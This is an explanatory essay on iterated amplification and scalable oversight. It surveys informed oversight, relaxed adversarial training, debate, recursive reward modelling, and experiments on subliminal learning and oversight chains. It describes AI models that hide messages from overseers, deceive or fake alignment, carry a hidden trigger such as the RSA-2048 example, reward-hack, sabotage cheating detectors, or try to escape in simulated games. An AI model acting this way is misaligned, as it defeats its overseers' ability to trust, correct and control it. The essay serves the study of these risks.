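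In the other, X has to draw a picture of a cat with no secret message hidden in it. If the overseer can't tell which pictures contain messages, it has to give them all the same score, and X has no incentive to leave the messages out. X could show that a picture contains a message by pointing to it, but no short demonstration shows that a picture has none. The Rubik's Cube program presents the same difficulty.

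The natural solution is for the overseer to look at how X produced the picture. Christiano suggested training a second model to explain X's reasoning. This model would share some of X's parameters so that it has access to what X has computed. The problem remains unsolved, partly because X's choices may depend on information that never appears as a step in its reasoning. A model trained on a million examples may have learned a pattern that indicates one action is better than another, without having any argument it could show to H.

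H could refuse to approve any action she doesn't understand. This would be safer, but X would have to give up actions that work for reasons nobody can explain, and Christiano thought such actions might be important for intelligent behaviour. Amplification might eventually enable H to understand them, but by then X may have found others that are even harder to understand.

A reader of Christiano's essays raised a further difficulty with the reward variant, which is that X may mislead the overseer without ever thinking about doing so. Training tries out many ways of thinking and keeps those that earn high scores, and one of them may happen to exploit a flaw in H's judgement. An overseer who searched X's reasoning for a plan to deceive would find nothing, because training kept that way of thinking only for its high scores.

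The imitation variant avoids this pressure because nobody scores X's answers. Christiano still thought the variant would need informed oversight to detect a model that had developed a hidden aim.

### Searching for the worst case

An overseer can only respond to what X does, and X may never show its worst behaviour in training. Hubinger gives a simple calculation in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. Suppose X has some fixed chance of behaving unacceptably on each question, and every chance from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand. If X then answers *n* questions in training without a failure, the probability of at least one failure in the next *m* questions is

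*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

After a million good answers, the risk of a failure is about 0.1% over the next thousand, 50% over the next million and 91% over the next ten million. A long record of good answers is reassuring only if X will have far fewer opportunities to fail in use than it had in training. The calculation also assumes that the questions in use are just like those in training, and a deceptive model would look for any difference between them.

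Christiano was mainly concerned with failures in which X keeps acting competently but pursues the wrong aim. He didn't hope to eliminate every mistake, but he saw adversarial training, verification and transparency as possible ways to prevent these failures.

In adversarial training, another system searches for inputs that make X behave badly, and X then trains on them. X may be in use for longer than its developers can search, so it may meet bad inputs that they didn't have time to find. If the search takes 2ᴺ seconds to reach the *N*th failure, a year of searching finds 24 failures, and a thousand years would find only ten more. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the method in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) on a model meant to reject passages of fiction in which someone gets hurt. Training on the failures that people found roughly doubled the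 time they took to find another with the help of a special tool, from 13 minutes to 26, but someone who wanted to fool the model still could.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research organisation FAR.AI, warns that general progress in AI may not solve this. Superhuman game-playing systems such as AlphaZero are highly vulnerable to opponents that search for their weaknesses, so a model's worst-case performance may keep lagging behind its average performance.

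Verification means proving mathematically that no input makes X behave badly. Such proofs are very difficult for large networks and need an exact definition of bad behaviour, which nobody has. Transparency means examining the inside of the network to see what it is computing. Christiano was somewhat hopeful about this because training makes a model intelligent only in the parts it uses during training. To pursue the wrong aim competently, X would have to use some of those same parts, so the overseer might find signs of it there. But if developers repeatedly trained away whatever they found, they might remove only the failures they could understand.

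### Checking the learner while it trains

In 2020, Hubinger described two versions of the imitation variant of iterated amplification that add a check for hidden aims. One uses *intermittent oversight*, in which the amplified system checks the learner for deception with transparency tools and adversarial attacks whenever training moves on to a new target.

The overseer in this version is always at least as strong as any system that X has learned to copy. But X may be stronger than those systems if it has found a more efficient way to do what they do, which it must do for the scheme to be practical. Deception may also be easier to hide than to detect. Since the inspection comes after a period of training, X may already be deceptive by then and conceal the evidence.

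Hubinger's other version, *relaxed adversarial training*, applies the check throughout training by adding a penalty to the loss:

total loss = imitation loss + *λ* × (estimated probability of catastrophe)

The amplified system estimates the probability, and *λ* sets how much weight the estimate gets. If this works, training steers X away from deception before any occurs.

A "relaxed" adversary only has to describe a situation in which the model would misbehave, while an ordinary adversary has to produce the input itself. For example, a deceptive model could behave well until it sees the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Somebody may publish the factors one day, but an ordinary adversary could never trigger the bad behaviour in training, because it would have to factor the number first. A relaxed adversary can describe the input as "an input that contains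 the factors of RSA-2048". The overseer then estimates how likely X is to see such an input and how likely X is to behave unacceptably if it does, and multiplies the two to get the penalty. If there is a 10% chance that X will see the factors and it would then certainly misbehave, the penalty is 0.1.

The overseer must understand X very well to make the second estimate, because it requires predicting what X would do with an input that nobody can produce. Hubinger lists this understanding among the conditions that still have to hold. X must also be unable to trick the overseer, and it must be possible to find a model that passes the check. Otherwise, training may produce a model that satisfies the overseer because its workings are hard to read.

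He hopes that the overseer can check whether the model is *myopic*, a simpler property than deception. In his sense, a myopic model chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as how close the answer is to what HCH would say, without considering its consequences. Such a model has no reason to deceive anyone for the sake of a later goal.

The overseer contains copies of X, so if X is deceptive, the helpers inspecting it are too. Hubinger proposes using an older version of X that people already trust as the helpers instead. If something looks wrong, the overseer can find where the problem began by going through the saved versions, repeatedly checking the middle one of those remaining. This takes about ten inspections for a thousand versions. Developers then retrain from just before that point. The method works only if inspections come often enough that X can't learn to fool the overseer in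 between.

Hubinger also considers adding the same penalty to the reward variant. The helpers might become better overseers, because training on approval teaches them to provide useful information. But X would already be learning to win H's approval by any means available, which could include hiding facts from H during an inspection.

All these checks take time and computation, and they limit which models developers can use. The reader who considered distillation the hardest step gave a 5% chance that building a very capable system with safe supervised learning would take OpenAI at most twice as long as building one without regard for safety. He gave a 30% chance that it would take at most ten times as long, and a 60% chance that it would take at most a hundred times as long. He made these guesses around 2019. Christiano was more optimistic. In 2017 he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance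 that his basic strategy could eventually train safe systems as capable as the best of their kind.

### Evidence from recent models

Researchers can now test some of these worries, although the closest experiments use other kinds of training. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain list and trained a student model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. When they used a teacher that had become misaligned through earlier training, its student sometimes gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, even though they had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

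The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same underlying model, and mostly vanished when they didn't. Cloud and colleagues prove a result that partly explains this. If teacher and student have the same starting point, a small enough step towards copying any of the teacher's outputs also moves the student towards the teacher in general, or at least not away from it.

Distillation in iterated amplification has this feature too, because X learns from answers that earlier versions of X helped to write. H could approve every answer and still pass on a trait that no answer shows. But the teacher in these experiments already had the trait, so the results show that a flaw can spread from one model to another, not that training can create a new one. An aligned teacher's good traits might spread in the same way. In the 2018 set-up, H or H' writes the final answer, which could weaken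 the effect.

The most relevant evidence for the reward variant is an experiment at Anthropic. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with malicious users. In one test, it tried 12% of the time to sabotage code for detecting cheating. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when carrying out tasks.

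The rewards came from automatic tests, which are much easier to fool than a person with many capable helpers. A good overseer would probably have noticed the cheating by reading the code. The experiment is still a reason to worry about rare mistakes in H's judgement, since a model that learns to exploit them may become less trustworthy on questions H judges correctly. The damage depended on how the model understood the task. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour didn't appear.

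Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other models can check it for signs of a hidden aim. This is the nearest present-day equivalent of informed oversight. In amplification, the overseer would be a person with several copies of a model about as capable as the one under inspection, and together they might follow reasoning that today's monitors can't. But a model may choose its answer first and write the reasoning to fit, which was the worry behind Radhakrishnan and colleagues' experiment. The overseer would then have to rely on tools that examine the network itself.

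## How much of the scheme is used to train AI today?

Developers now use most parts of iterated amplification separately, but none of the training methods compared below has all five parts in the table. The comparison covers only published methods, because laboratories don't disclose everything about how they train their models.

| Method | A person splits the question | AI helpers | A model learns from the result | The cycle repeats | Works without an external score |
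|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback guided by written principles | No | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
| AI critics that assist human raters | No | Yes | If developers train on the ratings | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Reasoning models trained on checked answers | No | No, one model works for longer | Yes | Yes | No |

### AI feedback and AI critics

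Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 to replace some human feedback with feedback from a model. People write a list of rules, the model uses the rules to criticise and revise its own answers, and developers use the results for both supervised and reinforcement learning, according to Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025).

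This resembles amplification followed by distillation, because the model does better with extra steps and then learns to do as well without them. The main difference is that people contribute in advance, instead of working on each question as H does. People might write a rule that the model should consider effects on poor districts when it plans transit, but nobody works through the parts of a particular plan to check whether the model applied the rule sensibly.

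AI critics point out possible flaws for a person to judge. Shah and colleagues give the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long, which would take even expert lawyers a very long time to check. A second model could point to a flaw in a few lines, and a lawyer could quickly judge whether it was real. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained a language model on critiques written by people, and its critiques helped both people and other models find problems in summaries. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained critics to find bugs in model-written code, and people who used the critics caught more bugs than people working alone.

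A person assisted by an AI critic is a small amplified system, and training a model on that person's ratings would be a form of the reward variant. But the person may still miss whatever the critic doesn't point out, and may be unable to tell whether a criticism is right.

### Reasoning models and the answer key

Many language models now write out long reasoning before they answer, and developers can train a model on its own successful reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues proposed an early version, the Self-Taught Reasoner, in 2022. The model works through problems, software compares each final answer with the correct one, and the model trains on the attempts that succeeded. The improved model then makes the next set of attempts.

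Suppose a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of five. If it makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The successful attempts are identified using the answer key, and training on them makes the model succeed more often, so it can begin to solve harder problems.

Training a model on its own attempts that match an answer key is closer to expert iteration than to iterated amplification. Longer reasoning and repeated attempts serve the same purpose as AlphaGo Zero's search, and the answer key serves the same purpose as the rules of Go. Without the key, software could keep the most common answer, but if four out of five attempts usually make the same mistake, the model would train on that mistake. Automatic checks are often available for mathematics and programming, but not for tasks like designing a transit system.

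The result of training is also different. Iterated amplification is supposed to train a model to do slow work quickly, whereas a reasoning model usually learns to write better long reasoning and still writes it out after training.

### When extra computation improves an answer

Both approaches work only if extra computation produces something worth learning from. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) divides this into two conditions: *coverage*, which means at least one of the model's attempts is good, and *identifiability*, which means there is some way to tell which one.

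They prove that being likely to suggest a good option (coverage) doesn't guarantee being able to tell which options are good (identifiability). If 99 of 100 options work and nothing shows which one is faulty, nearly every suggestion will be good, but making more suggestions won't help identify the faulty one.

Where there is some information, repetition can make the most of it. If each attempt is good with probability *α*, independently of the others, the chance that none of *k* attempts is good is (1 − *α*)ᵏ. Suppose a judge comparing a good attempt with a bad one picks the good one with probability ½ + *σ*. The chance that a majority of *r* independent votes picks the bad one is at most

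e^(−2*rσ*²)

If a judge is right only 55% of the time, the majority of about a thousand of its votes would be wrong less than 1% of the time. As with voting among helpers, this works only if the votes are independent.

In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, fixed bugs in real software. It solved 67.0% of 500 tasks with one attempt each. When it made eight attempts per task, at least one passed the hidden tests in 79.0% of tasks. Model judges that couldn't see those tests chose a passing attempt in 76.4% of tasks, which is 78% of the possible gain over a single attempt. On a set of hard mathematics problems, choosing among attempts raised the success rate from 48.8% to 71.2%, and perfect choices would have raised it to 75.0%.

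In the software experiment, increasing the number of attempts per task from eight to sixteen raised the highest score a perfect judge could reach only from 79.0% to 79.2%. With eight attempts, a better judge could not have fixed 89% of the remaining failures, because none of the attempts was right. In a separate test with another model's attempts, Sunkaraneni and colleagues kept the attempts the same but let the judge look at the rest of the software. The share of the possible gain that the judge recovered rose from 24% to 40%. In some other cases, a badly matched judge made the results worse than a single attempt.

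The same conditions apply to H. The copies have to produce something good, and H has to recognise it. Splitting a question can sometimes help a model that never solves the whole problem, because it may be able to solve the parts, as X did with σ^13. This experiment didn't test splitting, since each attempt was at the whole task. It also left the model's parameters fixed, so it is an example of amplification without distillation.

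### Debate

If a person can't tell whether an AI critic is right, another model can criticise the criticism. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, which turns this idea into a contest.

In amplification, copies of the model independently answer the subquestions for H, whereas in debate, opponents answer them and each has a reason to attack the other's weakest point.

In the transit example, one debater might support the first design with ten claims. The other disputes the forecast of passenger numbers, so the first defends the forecast with ten more claims, and so on. After six rounds, the full tree could have a million claims at the bottom, but the judge has followed only one path through it. A debater who plays well has to consider the whole tree, because the opponent could choose any path. With perfect play, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any problem in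 PSPACE, the same class that HCH reaches with trees of polynomial depth.

Debate works only if telling a lie without getting caught is harder than refuting one. A dishonest debater might answer the same question differently on different paths through the debate, giving whichever answer suits the argument at that point. One remedy is cross-examination, in which a debater can question the opponent with the opponent's memory of the debate erased. The opponent must answer without knowing which answer would help, and loses if the answer contradicts what the opponent said before. Obfuscated arguments are harder to deal with, and prover-estimator debate is an attempt to prevent them from winning.

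Experiments with debate up to early 2025 gave mixed results, according to Shah and colleagues. In two studies from 2022, people both debated and judged, and debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate helped when skilled people did the debating but not when GPT-4 did. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not significantly outperform asking a weak judge the question directly. The same year, Arnesen and colleagues trained models to debate and improved the judge's accuracy by about 4%.

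### Recursive reward modelling

In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, another close relative of iterated amplification. People train AI assistants on simpler tasks, then use them to help evaluate work on harder tasks. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the recursive part as a series of reward models, trained to predict people's preferences. Each gives feedback to other models in training, and as the reward models become more capable, they help train more powerful systems.

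To design a transit system, developers could train one assistant to check construction costs and another to forecast passenger numbers. People would use both to rate complete designs. Developers would then train a reward model to predict the ratings, and a planning model to earn high scores from the reward model. The planning model could later help people evaluate something larger, such as a region's housing policy.

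Recursive reward modelling splits up the work of evaluating an answer instead of splitting up the question, as iterated amplification does. It is therefore very close to the reward variant of iterated amplification and has the same weaknesses, though its helpers may be separate specialists instead of copies of one learner.

Shah and colleagues see choosing simpler tasks for the helpers as the main difficulty. The 2018 amplification experiments largely avoided this because the program's rule determined which subquestions X had to practise on. But someone planning a series of assistants for transit design would have to predict which kinds of help the evaluators will need.

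### Where amplification stands in Google DeepMind's plan

DeepMind's plan, published in April 2025, groups amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling under the name *amplified oversight*. The plan's standard for all three is that feedback on an AI system's answer should be as good as a person could give if they understood all of the system's reasons for the answer and had unlimited ability to reflect. Such feedback would be much like the considered judgement that HCH was meant to capture.

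Shah and colleagues give iterated amplification only two sentences. They describe it as building up a training signal from the answers to easier subquestions, which a person initially has to combine. They plan to concentrate on debate instead. They find its theoretical properties compelling because these let researchers study parts of the problem before superhuman systems exist, and language models now make it possible to study debate in practice too. They present a research agenda and don't say that DeepMind trains any model by iterated amplification.

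Amplified oversight is also only one part of DeepMind's plan. It deals with flaws in the training signal, but a model could learn the wrong aim even from a good signal. DeepMind intends to reduce that risk by training on a wider range of difficult situations, and to limit the damage from any misaligned model by monitoring it and restricting its access. Shah and colleagues also note that a model, like Christiano's translator, may have good reasons for an answer that nobody can put into words. Most methods of amplified oversight depend on explanations, so they may not be able to use such reasons.

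### Chains of overseers

Repetition is the hardest part of the scheme to test, because testing many rounds requires many generations of models. Joshua Engels and colleagues, whose *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* gave the earlier estimate for chains of overseers, approached it by having language models play four games against each other. In each game, a "Guard" tries to supervise a "Houdini" that is trying to get past it.

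| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group of six | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

These are the chances when the final system is 400 Elo points above the original overseer in general ability and the number of links in between is chosen to maximize them. The result for debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guesses at random is right half the time.

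Engels and colleagues didn't run an actual chain. They measured how skill at each game changes with a model's general ability, then calculated the result for a chain in which every link has to hold. If the Guard's rating at the game is *E*_G and Houdini's is *E*_H, the chance that the Guard wins is

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400))

Adding links can help only when the game favours the overseer. Suppose skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and the Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal ability. If the target is 400 points more capable, a single Guard has a 50% chance of success. Two links with a gap of 200 points each have a 76% chance per link, or 58% together. With four links, the total falls to 52% because there are more chances to fail. If neither side has an advantage at equal ability, one link succeeds 9% of the time and two links succeed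 6%.

Amplification can be seen as a way to give the overseer an advantage over its successor, by using a group of copies that does better than a single copy. Most of the Guards in these games were single models, so the results don't measure how large that advantage would be. The games were also artificial, since the models acted deceptively because they were instructed to.

### A method for tasks that don't split

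Some questions may need several kinds of expertise and have no useful subquestions. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) suggests dividing the work by field of expertise instead of splitting up the question. For example, a cardiologist may not be able to diagnose a patient but can say that the problem isn't in the heart. The cardiologist sees the whole case, so this avoids the loss of skill that comes from showing each helper only a fragment.

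Their method applies to questions with *K* possible answers. Each question goes to an expert on one randomly chosen answer, who says whether that answer is correct. Suppose the expert rules it out. A model that answered correctly can't have chosen it, and a model that answered wrongly will have chosen it with probability 1/(*K* − 1). If *q* is the share of these questions on which the model avoided the answer that the expert ruled out, its accuracy is approximately

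*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

If each question has four possible answers, a model that avoids the excluded one 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. Nobody needs to know the right answer to any of the questions to make this estimate.

The estimate is correct on average but noisy. To make it as precise as one based on full answers, developers need 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many questions, or nearly four times as many in this example. For a set of Japanese financial reports with 16 possible industries, the estimate had a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points.

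Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to improve problem-solving systems built from language models. Software generated many ways of organising the models, and the estimated accuracy determined which ones to keep. The chosen systems did better than hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. This selects an arrangement of existing models and doesn't train a new one. The researchers simulated the experts' judgements from known answers. The method also needs a fixed list of options, so it could help to find the faulty component in a machine but not to invent a new design.

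### The cost of a safe method

Christiano wanted iterated amplification to produce models about as capable as the best people could build by other means, at a similar cost. Otherwise, competition would push developers towards unsafe methods that are cheaper or more powerful.

The 2018 experiments give only a rough idea of the human labour needed. The shortest path task needed 24,000 calls to the program that stood in for H. If a person spent 15 minutes on each, as in Ought's design, the calls would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. At a day each, they would take about a century. A large laboratory could pay many people to do this work at once, but Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more calls.

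The extra computation may be less of an obstacle than it was in 2018, because developers of reasoning models already pay for long reasoning and many attempts. With one comparison between each pair of attempts, Sunkaraneni and colleagues' small model solved 75.5% of the software tasks at $0.97 per task. They cite 76.4% at $1.05 per task for a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking, though they warn that the conditions differed. Amplifying the small model cost about as much as using a larger one, but at the frontier there is no larger model to use instead. Distillation would also avoid most of this cost when the model is used, because developers would pay for the slow system only to produce training data.

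When answers can be checked automatically, training on them needs no human labour for each answer, so developers have little commercial reason to involve H. Amplification would have to be justified by its results on tasks without such a check. The main alternative there is ordinary human feedback, which is much simpler to collect, and the advantage of better judgements may not be visible for years if the mistakes they prevent take that long to appear.

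### Christiano's later work

After leaving OpenAI in 2021, Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center and later worked on evaluating advanced models for the US government, according to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI*. His research moved towards *eliciting latent knowledge*, a problem closely related to informed oversight that he and colleagues set out in 2021. The problem is how to get a model to report what it knows when people can't check the report.

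For example, a model might learn to say what is true, or to say what a well-informed person would believe. The two give the same answers whenever that person is right, so the person's feedback can't distinguish between them. A better overseer would make fewer mistakes, but the problem would remain wherever they made one. Shah and colleagues take this work to suggest that improving human oversight may not be enough, and that training may also need some constraint that favours honest models. This matters for amplification because it is a way of improving the overseer.

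Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. He said that rapid progress could lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Raj, 2026, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). One reason he gave was that alignment remains difficult, and he didn't think the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

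*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises Christiano's view, from an interview that November, that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help with the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The wording is Patel's, and the judgement covers alignment methods in general without singling out iterated amplification. Christiano also argued that laboratories should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research from theft, because otherwise they couldn't slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. If developers had time to slow down, a safe method wouldn't have to match the unsafe ones so closely on cost.
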